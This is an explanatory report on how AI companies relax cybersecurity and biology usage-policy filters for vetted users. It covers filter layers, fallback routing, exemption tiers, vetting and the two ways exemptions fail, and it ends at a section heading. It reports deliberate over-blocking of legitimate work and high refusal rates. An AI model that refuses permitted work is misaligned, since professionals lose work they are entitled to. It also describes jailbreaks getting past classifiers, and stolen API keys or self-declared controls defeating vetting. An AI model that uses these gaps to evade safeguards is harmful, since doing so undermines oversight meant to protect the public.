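# Exemptions from AI Usage-Policy Filters for Vetted Researchers and Organisations: How They Work and How They Fail

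## What the filters do and why some users are exempted

Companies that run large AI models publish a usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with the models, and enforce part of it automatically. Enforcement is unusually strict for hacking and biology because the newest models are capable enough to help with a real attack. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, both use filters (also called classifiers), which are separate automated systems that check requests and answers and block or divert those they classify as risky. The filters also stop a lot of legitimate work, since a security analyst studying a computer virus uses much the same words as the person who wrote it. Both companies therefore grant exemptions that relax particular filters for people and organisations they have vetted, who must still follow the usage policy.

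### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a hospital analyst finds a suspicious program on an office computer, copies its code, and asks a model to explain what the program does and how it spreads.

The first check is on the analyst's account. If the analyst has recently sent many requests that looked risky, OpenAI may temporarily run extra checks on everything the account sends to its larger GPT-5.6 models, including requests unrelated to security. Anthropic also considers what it calls "account trust signals", but does not list them.

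The request next goes through the input filter, a smaller AI system that sorts permitted content from risky content. Anthropic trains its filters using a "constitution", a written set of rules on what is allowed and what is forbidden. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. The filter may therefore react to the malware in the analyst's request, even if the analyst words the request carefully. Malware analysis is also a borderline case. The early October 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page on the company's cybersecurity exemptions, lists it among the kinds of work that the filters may interrupt.

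If a request passes the filter, the model may still refuse it. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives stealing credentials as an example. When a model refuses, it writes a reply declining the request. A filter stops the exchange from outside the model, and software calling the model may get an error code instead of a written reply. The two can look alike on screen, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) blurs the distinction further by describing some filter blocks "as a model refusing to respond". The distinction matters for exemptions because relaxing a filter does not retrain the model.

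An output filter checks the answer while the model writes it. It catches dangerous replies to questions that looked harmless. Anthropic's filters can cut an answer off partway through. OpenAI may instead hold back the text while a further check runs, and not show it if it fails that check.

What happens after a block depends on the product and the type of request. Claude's apps rerun the flagged request on a less capable model, which is called fallback routing. For example, a flagged cybersecurity request to Claude Opus 5.5 goes to the older Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards, so the second attempt can fail too. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on Opus 4.8 until they switch back. The filter may then trigger again because the flagged message is still in the conversation. Developers who use the API, which lets software send requests to Claude directly, get no fallback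 unless they set one up. Anthropic blocks some types of request without rerunning them, including attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning.

OpenAI has tried more than one way of moving risky requests to a weaker model. In early 2026, according to its *Cyber Safety*, it rerouted high-risk traffic from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the weaker GPT-5.2. In the middle of the year, with GPT-5.6, it began giving users the option to retry with a weaker model. Its current help pages still list automatic rerouting as a possible response to a flagged request.

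The last layer checks exchanges after the answer has been sent. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers over past traffic. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), these can outperform the live classifiers because nobody is waiting for a reply, so they can use more time and computing power. Human reviewers may then look at what the classifiers flag. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an API customer whose suspicious activity passes a set threshold can temporarily lose access to the model while the company reviews the activity. The later review thus affects the account check on the analyst's next request.

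### Why the wording of a request is not enough

The hospital analyst's question is a dual-use request, meaning that it can serve legitimate or harmful ends. The hospital wants to clean its machines, but a criminal who has obtained someone else's virus might ask the same question in order to adapt it. OpenAI gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who plans to fix the flaws or from an intruder who plans to exploit them and is lying about whose code it is.

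Beneficial and dangerous work also overlap in biology. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, whose developers isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. People with bad intentions know about this overlap and can disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research.

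Anthropic responds by deliberately setting its filters to block some requests that are probably benign, and calls this extra territory a "safety margin". A wide margin catches more disguised attacks and limits what a partly successful jailbreak (a prompt built to get around the safeguards) can reach, but it also blocks more harmless requests from ordinary users. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new filter that stopped the technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic retrained a filter on variations of known jailbreaks and cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, while false alarms on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

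Better filters can reduce the need for exemptions but not eliminate it. Anthropic rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology filter in the summer of 2026, and in its own tests biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85%, without anyone having to prove who they were. So a large share of the earlier blocks happened because the filter was crude, not because the requests were ambiguous. But the improvement mostly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to a weaker model, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. A better filter can't settle requests like these from the text alone, because the text doesn't show who is asking, for whom, or with whose permission.

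Companies therefore collect those facts separately. OpenAI weighs identity checks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. When considering exemptions from its biological-weapons filters, Anthropic examined whether an organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with company policies and how well it protected its information. Passing such checks does not make an individual request safe. An approved penetration tester, who is hired to attack organisations' systems and report weaknesses, may have permission to attack one network but not another. OpenAI limits exempted work to systems that users own or have explicit permission to test, and holds users responsible for staying within that limit.

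### What an exemption relaxes and what it leaves alone

An exemption mainly changes the live filters. Under the 2025 arrangement, Anthropic's real-time biological-weapons filters did not restrict model output for some vetted customers. Its cybersecurity exemptions cover only some blocked work. According to the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, users could be exempted from blocks on "high risk dual use", such as exploiting a vulnerability, but "prohibited use", such as writing ransomware, stayed blocked even for approved users. Approval in one field also does not carry over to another. According to the current edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the biology safeguards still apply to everyone in the cybersecurity programme.

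OpenAI tells approved customers that they may still meet filters that "block, slow, or reroute" a request, as well as refusals by the model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), however, reported that the lower of the company's two levels of access gives defenders the GPT-5.6 Sol model "without its system-level cyber guardrails". OpenAI's account is the safer guide here because it is more recent and includes instructions for handling blocks.

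It is less clear whether exemptions cover refusals by the model itself. OpenAI advertises "reduced refusals", but according to its troubleshooting page, the reduction applies to certain system-level blocks and the model may still decline. A company can go further by offering a different model. OpenAI's higher level of access includes models that its *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) describes as purpose-trained for cybersecurity.

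Exempted users' activity is normally still reviewed afterwards, often more strictly. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme requires customers to let the company store their prompts and answers, except for some organisations that already have zero data retention (ZDR), under which it stores neither. By default, the programme also requires human review of what the automated systems flag. The reasoning comes from the safety policy behind Anthropic's 2025 filters, which requires a company that gives trusted users a less protected model to show that other controls provide "equivalent levels of assurance". Vetting, secure access, monitoring and stored logs are meant to make up for the missing filter.

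### From manual vetting to tiers

Anthropic switched on its biological-weapons filters in May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4. In principle they also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the automated tests the company published before release dealt mainly with biology. Anthropic adopted the filters as a precaution, without having established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. From the start, users with a legitimate business need could get an exemption if they passed manual vetting.

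Cybersecurity programmes followed in 2026. On February 5, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model whose hacking ability it rated "High" under its risk framework. Individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could request access for a whole team. OpenAI hoped at the time that "very few users" would need to join.

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with filters for prohibited and high-risk hacking requests, and opened its Cyber Verification Program (CVP) to professionals whose work the filters would catch. Anthropic was restricting a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations, and released Opus 4.7 partly to test the safeguards on a less capable model first.

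Both programmes later split into tiers, levels of exemption that differ in the work they permit and their entry requirements. OpenAI did this first, on August 10, with *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The whole programme is now called Daybreak, and its tiers are Blue and Red. By then, Axios reported, many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, although OpenAI had hoped in February that hardly anyone would need an exemption. In early October, Anthropic replaced its single level with three, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access.

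Before the October change, CVP approval relaxed filters only on models that any paying customer could use. It can now also give access to Mythos models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company offers these only to vetted organisations because they are highly capable in both cybersecurity and biology. Life scientists have separate routes through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program and OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is for selected institutions.

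### The two ways an exemption fails

A false block is a block or refusal of work that the user has approval to do. If the hospital's exemption covers malware analysis but the analyst's question still goes to a weaker model, that is a false block. The term is narrower than "false positive", which covers any harmless request that a filter catches. If a filter blocks an unapproved student's innocent question, that is a false positive but not a false block. Blocking an approved tester's ransomware request is neither, because the policy calls for that block. Anthropic has said that approved users may still find legitimate work blocked.

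An exemption fails in the opposite way when it is overbroad and relaxes the filters for people, traffic or purposes that the approval was never meant to cover. For example, a thief could steal the API key of a laboratory that is exempt from the biology filters. The key is the secret code that identifies the laboratory's software to the company, so the thief's requests would look like the laboratory's and the filters would stay off for them too.

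In 2025, Anthropic considered both this case and a malicious applicant getting through vetting, and judged both unlikely. It cited its vetting, its monitoring of trusted customers and its efforts to detect leaked keys. These are reasonable safeguards, but Anthropic had stronger evidence for the filters themselves. Testers had attacked an earlier version of the filters in a public challenge, and of the 339 people who got past them on the first harmful question, only four did so on all eight. Anthropic described the obstacles to abusing the exemption route but published no comparable test of them.

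Users are also more likely to report a false block than an overbroad exemption. A false block usually shows them a message and interrupts their work, so they have good reason to complain, whereas someone with an overbroad exemption gets an ordinary answer and has no reason to report it.

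## Deciding what an exemption permits

Whether a block is false or an exemption is too broad depends on what the company meant the approval to cover. So before it vets anyone, the company sorts activities into those open to every user, those open only to vetted users, and those closed to everyone.

### Three groups of activity

Anthropic sorted uses this way for its first biological-weapons filters. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a constitution for the filters that covered prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and a middle group of uses that could be legitimate but were also relevant to the threats that concerned Anthropic. The company generated artificial requests and answers for each group and trained the filters on them. The middle group holds the dual-use requests, which an exemption can permit for vetted users while the filters still block them for the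 public.

*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) uses much the same division to measure how models handle biology questions, with a test of 542 prompts written by subject experts. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, thinks models should restrict the most dangerous topics for everyone, open "dual-use research of concern" to verified researchers, and answer ordinary biology questions from anyone. Its division is not fully independent of Anthropic's, since Anthropic had consulted people from SecureBio about biological threats.

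Companies also change which requests they allow from all users. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic began letting everyone search software for vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. According to *Made with Fable 5.1*, requests for penetration testing, exploit generation and the scanning of compiled programs still went to Anthropic's Opus models. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filters than on Fable 5. Part of that drop came from the rule change rather than a more accurate filter, because the new rule permits some requests that the filter correctly stopped under the old one. The safeguards on Anthropic's generally available models still "block most cyber work", according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

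In cybersecurity, whether work is allowed depends on the system owner's permission. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits looking for or exploiting vulnerabilities in a system without its owner's authorisation. Testers may do the same work on their own systems, on systems whose owners have agreed, or within the terms of a bug bounty, a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. A filter can't check for that permission, so the companies define their tiers by type of work instead.

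### Anthropic's three cybersecurity tiers

Until October 2026, the CVP had a single level of approval, which could lift the blocks on high-risk dual use but not those on prohibited use. A hospital analyst who needed a virus explained therefore applied for the same approval as a firm whose business is writing attack tools.

The three current tiers separate those two applicants. Anthropic describes them as follows:

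| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, building detection tools, sorting and validating vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming (simulated attacks), imitating known attackers, developing offensive tools and exploits | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the highest-severity techniques |
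| Intended users | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, bug bounty hunters, individual researchers | Penetration testing firms and in-house red teams | Teams that test systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit; individual approval covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |

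The user limits shrink as the permitted work gets more dangerous. Working in a sensitive industry doesn't by itself move an organisation up a tier. Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure to need only Defense Access, because they protect their systems rather than attack them.

Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical-world damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent. Anthropic introduces this list with "including", so it isn't complete. Most of the items are effects or purposes, whereas the most dangerous tier is defined by its targets. A team with Specialized Access may attack a power grid's control system with the operator's authorisation, but presumably has to stop before it damages any equipment.

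The list leaves some cases unclear. It names extortion but not ransomware. The usage policy bans creating ransomware but makes an exception for authorised security testing and tool development. Red Team Access covers "adversary emulation", and a realistic drill might involve a harmless program that behaves like ransomware. A red team can't tell from these rules alone whether Claude should help write that program. The ban on stated malicious intent is clearer but applies only when people disclose that intent.

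An approval also limits whose systems and products the work can serve. By default, the CVP covers only internal use, which is work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. So a penetration testing firm with Red Team Access can't use it for clients until Anthropic separately approves that service. Anthropic will consider managed services, in which the firm's own staff operate Claude and customers receive only finished, reviewed work. It will also consider defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, but only under Defense Access. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

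All three tiers include the same model families: Mythos, Opus and Sonnet. Moving up a tier changes the work that Claude will help with.

### OpenAI's two tiers and their models

Daybreak Blue, much like Anthropic's Defense Access, covers defensive work, including malware analysis, incident response and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing, red teaming and exploit development. Only organisations can now apply for Red, while individuals can apply for Blue.

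OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published before the company introduced these names, gives an example that shows where the more dangerous work begins. A user asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used set of tools for building websites. With ordinary safeguards, GPT-5.5 declined or the system flagged the chat, but with trusted access the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. The user then asked the model to run the exploit against a live target. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and offered defensive checks, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model for a smaller group of approved defenders, attacked a test service and retrieved information about the machine.

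In that example, the boundary ran between writing an exploit in a laboratory setting and using it on a live system. OpenAI has since listed writing such demonstration exploits under Red, which would put the first request above Blue as well. The same job can therefore need a different approval a few months later.

Daybreak approval also works differently from one model to the next. In OpenAI's terms, "standard safeguards" are the ones that everybody gets, and "reduced refusals" are the relaxed version for approved users:

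| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals, if the user turns them on |
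| Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, for existing approved users only |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

Suppose a team with Blue approval analyses malware on GPT-6 Sol and then switches to GPT-6.2 Astra. The approval is still valid and the work still falls within Blue, but the team now gets the same safeguards as someone with no approval. The same thing happens if it switches to GPT-6.2 Sol, and the similar names make that change easier to miss. OpenAI advises Blue users who want reduced refusals to choose a model that supports them, such as GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, so they may have to give up the newer model to keep their exemption.

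OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in its overview, but caution about stronger models is a likely reason. In August, Axios reported that the company had delayed Astra after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. OpenAI says it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue customers, so the current restriction may be temporary.

### Relaxing a filter, retraining a model or switching models

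Blue and Red also differ technically. Both relax the safeguards around general-purpose models, but only Red includes models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

In August, OpenAI compared the two approaches with an internal test called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. The requests involved linking several exploits into one attack, getting around login checks, gaining higher privileges on a system, and other advanced tasks. OpenAI measured how often each model responded to them:

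| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI said at the time that Blue removed its system-level safeguards, yet completion rose by only half a percentage point because GPT-5.6 Sol itself still refused almost all of these requests. In one published example, a user asked for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts Chrome's cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol refused in nearly the same words with and without Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied.

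Blue could still be useful despite the 2.0% figure. OpenAI designed the test to show what GPT-5.6-Cyber adds, and the categories it names are mostly work that needs Red. The result provides little evidence about malware analysis or incident response, where a filter may well be the main obstacle.

The 95% figure measures willingness, since a reply counts whether or not the exploit in it would work. GPT-5.6-Cyber's lead was much less consistent in OpenAI's tests of skill. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits, and at finding and rating previously unknown vulnerabilities. It did worse than Sol on a test that combined finding vulnerabilities with reporting them, which OpenAI attributes partly to shorter and less detailed reports. On a harder exploitation test, Sol with Blue access performed best within the standard limit of 300 turns, and the gap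 narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. OpenAI had trained the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, and didn't intend it to be much more capable.

The completion rate also doesn't measure how well a model distinguishes honest requests from dishonest ones. The Chrome example doesn't indicate who owns the computer, and a thief could use the same program. In May, OpenAI had listed credential theft among the activities that stayed blocked for users with trusted access. If a model complies with nearly every such request, the company has to rely on vetting, account security and monitoring to keep thieves from using it.

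Anthropic's main method is largely a change of filters, although the model's name changes too. Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can get, are the same model with different safeguards. If a request triggers Fable's filters, a weaker Opus model answers instead. Vetted users on Mythos get the stronger model for the kinds of work their approval covers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its normal safeguards on, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The safeguards probably explain much of that gap, since the underlying model is the same, although some of it could be chance.

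Each method has practical drawbacks. A company can relax a filter for one customer and restore it later without changing the model, but the model itself may still refuse some of the customer's requests. Retraining deals with those refusals, but the company then has a second model to test, secure and eventually replace. OpenAI will remove the API version of GPT-5.5-Cyber on February 1, 2027, so its users have to move to another model before then. Specialised models can also fall behind general ones. OpenAI's newest general models belong to the 6.2 series, while its newest cybersecurity model is GPT-6 Cyber, so a Red customer may have to choose between the latest model and the most permissive one. Fallback to a weaker model needs no vetting and limits what an attacker can get, but it is often the problem that an honest professional needs an exemption to solve.

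### Exemptions for biology

Anthropic's first biology exemptions applied to its 2025 filters, which targeted a narrow range of information about biological weapons. The company expected these filters to interrupt little legitimate work, and it offered exemptions to organisations with which it already had a relationship. The "targeted exemptions from certain classifier actions" turned off particular filter responses rather than the whole system. Anthropic kept the right to turn the filters back on if it found misuse or work outside the agreed scope.

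In 2026, Anthropic reversed the starting point by launching Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because its tests showed that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. The company accepted that this would frustrate biologists for a while, since waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release for every other user by weeks or months.

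To narrow the filter in the August update, Anthropic rewrote the constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the filter on new examples. It then checked that the filter still reacted to harmful and dual-use research. The update thus narrowed the safety margin but kept dual-use research within the filter's scope. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it described the 85% drop in fallbacks more narrowly, as applying to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

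The range of questions a model answers for everyone can also grow over time. SecureBio ran its test repeatedly in October and early November 2026 on models from ten developers. Most scores barely changed, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless biology questions rose from about 37% to 57%. A researcher who applied for an exemption in October might have needed it less a month later. Even at the higher score, the model seems to have refused many questions that SecureBio thinks everyone should be able to ask.

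Professional biologists had to wait for a separate access programme. In late August, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, researchers in biology and chemistry were still limited to Opus-class models, and a programme for Mythos access had only just enrolled its first participants. That programme, now the Life Sciences Verification Program (LSVP), gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 with restrictions on research biology that only the LSVP relaxes, so access to the model alone isn't enough to do the restricted work.

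OpenAI has several routes for biologists, divided by model and type of customer:

- OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is the application page for organisations that want to use the company's mainline models. An approved customer may use the access only for the activities described in its application, which can range from vaccine development to supervised teaching.
- A separate model, GPT-Rosalind, is for organisations that need OpenAI's most capable biology models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), it left its preview stage on September 11 and is now available worldwide to eligible organisations.
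- Selected institutions that have service agreements with the company can join its life science special access programme, under which OpenAI permits its models to give more detailed answers on dual-use topics.
- Developers and government partners working on defences against biological threats have their own route, which is the subject of OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

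The first route permits work on a described project, whereas a cybersecurity tier permits a standard list of activities. A project description gives the company a clearer idea of what to expect, but it leaves more doubt about what is permitted when the research takes an unexpected turn, as it often does.

A network's owner can consent to an attack on it, which makes the attack a test rather than a crime, but nobody can give that kind of consent for a pathogen that might infect strangers. Anthropic's usage policy reflects this difference. It bans modifying, designing or testing biological agents to adjust how deadly or transmissible they are, or how well they resist treatment, and this ban has no exception for authorised research like the one in the policy's hacking rules. The company may tailor restrictions by contract for some government customers. Other researchers could hold an LSVP approval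 and still break the policy with an experiment that their own institution has authorised. Some of that work may also belong to the "dual-use research of concern" that SecureBio would open to verified researchers, so SecureBio and Anthropic might not permit the same experiments.

### When the work involves both fields

A cybersecurity exemption leaves the biology filters on. This makes no difference to most security teams, but it can matter a lot to those who protect laboratories, hospitals and drug companies.

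Suppose the infected computer in the hospital belongs to its virology laboratory, and the malicious program has been copying research files. The analyst has Defense Access, which covers malware analysis. But Claude has to read the stolen files to work out what the program was looking for, and the biology filter also checks those files. If they contain instructions for growing a virus, the filter may interrupt the investigation, and no setting in the CVP will prevent that.

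Sometimes the analyst can get around this by giving Claude only the malicious code and having a person read the laboratory's documents. Other jobs are harder to split. A company that makes DNA to order might hire a red team to test whether an intruder could get its software to accept an order for a dangerous sequence. The team needs help with attacking software and recognising dangerous biology, often in the same request.

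The LSVP likewise relaxes safeguards only for life science research, so a biologist who wants to test the security of a laboratory's software is still subject to the cybersecurity filters. An organisation that does both kinds of work would have to qualify for two programmes with different entry rules. Anthropic doesn't explain in its CVP instructions whether both exemptions can apply to a single request. Similarly, Daybreak relaxes only cybersecurity safeguards, and OpenAI handles biology through separate applications.

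## Vetting applicants

Before a company admits applicants to a tier, its reviewers need to check that the applicants are who they claim to be, that their security work is legitimate, that the owner of each system has agreed to the test, and that the applicants can protect their access from theft. No single document covers all of this. A genuine passport doesn't show that its holder's work is legitimate, and even an honest consultant might leave an API key in a public file.

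| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Government photo ID, live selfie | The applicant is a real person using their own name | What the person wants the access for |
| Business registration number, company email address | The organisation exists and the applicant has some connection to it | Whether the organisation is honest |
| Certifications, credit for finding a flaw, a past test report | The applicant has done real security work | Whether the next job has the owner's permission |
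| Confirmation that somebody with authority approves each test | The organisation has a procedure for authorising jobs | Whether the team follows it every time |
| Hardware security keys, short-lived API keys | A thief would struggle to use the account | Whether the rightful user will misuse it |

### Applying to Anthropic

The hospital analyst whose malware question was blocked may not be the right person to apply, because Anthropic accepts one application per organisation, submitted by an owner or administrator of its account. The hospital needs a paid plan, and a Team plan qualifies only for Defense Access. The administrator must also apply from the account the hospital will use for the work, because approval doesn't carry over to its other accounts. Nobody can edit or cancel a submitted application, so correcting a wrong choice usually requires a new application.

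Anthropic and OpenAI both use an outside company, Persona, to check identities. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and applicants may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept scans, digital IDs, student cards or employee badges. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Many checks fail for simple reasons such as a blurry photo, so applicants get several attempts and can then ask Anthropic for help.

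For Defense Access, most of the process consists of the applicant describing the security work, declaring that some basic account protections are in place and accepting the terms. Anthropic's instructions don't require a certificate or a publication. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report, described eligible researchers as those "with a record of reported vulnerabilities". Anthropic's instructions don't include that condition, though a reviewer may well give weight to such a record.

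An applicant's description of their work matters, but it is hard to tell how much. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email sent when the programme had one level, told an applicant that the company had adjusted its safeguards "to allow for the cyber use cases you described". It then listed the general activities the approval allowed, such as basic penetration testing and bug bounty work.

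The earlier programme could involve little paperwork, and one person's published work could be enough for approval. In May 2026 the person behind AppSec Santa, a single-author security research practice, asked Claude Code to explain a worm that looks for the login tokens of AI coding tools, and a filter blocked the question. The researcher filled in the application at noon, naming the practice and citing its published article on the worm along with analyses by three security companies. Approval arrived at 3:27 that afternoon, and Claude then answered much the same question in detail. This is a single case, and the researcher reconstructed the original question from memory.

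### Evidence for the higher tiers

Red Team Access requires much more. Anthropic sorts applicants into four types and lists what each should prepare, while warning that a match doesn't guarantee approval:

| Applicant | Evidence |
|---|---|
| In-house red team | Proof of a security programme, such as an independent audit or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year; the team's name, lead and rough size; confirmation that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; and one proof of skill, which can be certified testers, public research or a redacted test report |
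| Security or penetration testing firm | One of these in the firm's own name: a recent credit in the CVE catalogue, authority to assign CVE numbers, full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or a testing accreditation |
| Smaller testing firm without any of those | All of these: a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two certified testers, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months |
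| Government red team | The team's name, lead and rough size; confirmation that somebody approves each test in advance; and one proof of skill |

A CVE credit names whoever found a software flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue that numbers known flaws. Reviewers can check the credit without relying on the applicant. Anthropic prefers this kind of evidence and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

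The lists are better at showing that applicants are competent than that a particular job is authorised. In-house and government teams must confirm that they get permission before each test, but they don't have to show the permissions. The list for established firms omits even that confirmation. To get the separate approval for client work, a firm explains how the service runs and names a company officer who signs off, but it must still make sure that each client owns the network it wants tested.

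Anthropic also leaves much of the vetting of individual users to their employers. A red team's application must give the team's name, lead and approximate size, but not the name of every user. The organisation may add only members of that team, and it must declare that it carries out background checks. So if a dishonest tester works for a reputable firm, Anthropic relies on the firm to notice.

Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have authority to test critical systems, and must describe what they can't do with Red Team Access, the lower tier. A team that has already used Red Team Access will find that description much easier to write.

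### Protecting the account

Each of Anthropic's tiers adds to the security controls an organisation must declare. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication, in which users need more than a password to log in, and new API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, the login method must also resist phishing, and long-lived keys will no longer be allowed. Red Team Access already requires phishing-resistant logins, along with accounts on the organisation's own domain, devices it controls, background checks and limits on outgoing network traffic. Specialized Access adds single sign-on, meaning one company login for every tool, and malware protection on managed devices.

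These declarations are weaker evidence than they look, because the applicant makes them. Anthropic's software can verify how soon an API key expires, but not whether an employer checked a tester's background.

OpenAI requires individual applicants to register at least one physical security key, a small device that proves the owner is present at login, and checks signed information from the key about its model. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the identity check connects a person to the account and supports the decision to approve them, and the key then protects the account at later logins. Neither protects against an approved user who decides to attack somebody.

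### Applying to OpenAI

Individuals apply for Daybreak Blue from their own ChatGPT account. OpenAI requires them to be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. Before verifying their identity, they must turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and login codes sent by email or text message. They register two sign-in methods, including the physical key, and save a set of recovery keys. If they lose all of these, they may be permanently locked out of the account.

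Applicants then go through an identity check, which Biometric Update describes as a government ID check plus "know your customer" checks like those banks carry out, with signals such as the condition of the applicant's device. OpenAI may also ask about the applicant's abilities and intended work, but the published checklist deals mostly with identity and account security and has no counterpart to Anthropic's lists of certificates and reports.

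Organisations follow a different route, set out in OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*:

1. The organisation fills in an intake form.
2. Persona emails the contact named on the form to carry out a "Know Your Business" check.
3. OpenAI reviews whether the organisation is eligible and suitable.
4. OpenAI confirms whether it has approved Blue, Red or both.

According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may check a business against official registration or tax records and screen it for risk. Organisations with Red approval must also enforce single sign-on wherever they use it. A large contract doesn't guarantee approval for either tier.

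OpenAI publishes less than Anthropic about what counts as good evidence, which makes it harder for honest applicants to judge whether to apply and for dishonest ones to prepare a convincing application. Anthropic's openness makes both easier, although several items on its lists, such as a CVE credit or an accreditation, are difficult to fake because an outside body keeps the record.

### Waiting, rejection and second attempts

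Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though heavy demand was slowing Red Team reviews in October. It sets no target time for Specialized Access. An organisation that applies for a higher tier gets a lower one while it waits, if it qualifies, so a red team can start its defensive work. OpenAI's onboarding guide gives no target time for a decision.

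Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, and recommends doing so when something has changed or they have stronger evidence. With Daybreak, applicants can repeat a failed verification only if the system offers another attempt. OpenAI does not let its support staff overturn the decision, grant access or explain the checks behind it.

Applicants who are rejected without an explanation may not know what to fix. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a ChatGPT Plus subscriber describes completing the Persona check and then getting a message that either the identity check had failed or the account was ineligible. A new photo might fix a failed identity check but wouldn't make an ineligible account eligible. The subscriber had saved technical records in which OpenAI's system listed the account as eligible before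 the check. One user's records can't show how common the problem is, but OpenAI says it later withdrew access from some individuals because of a technical error in its verification process.

### How many applicants a review gets wrong

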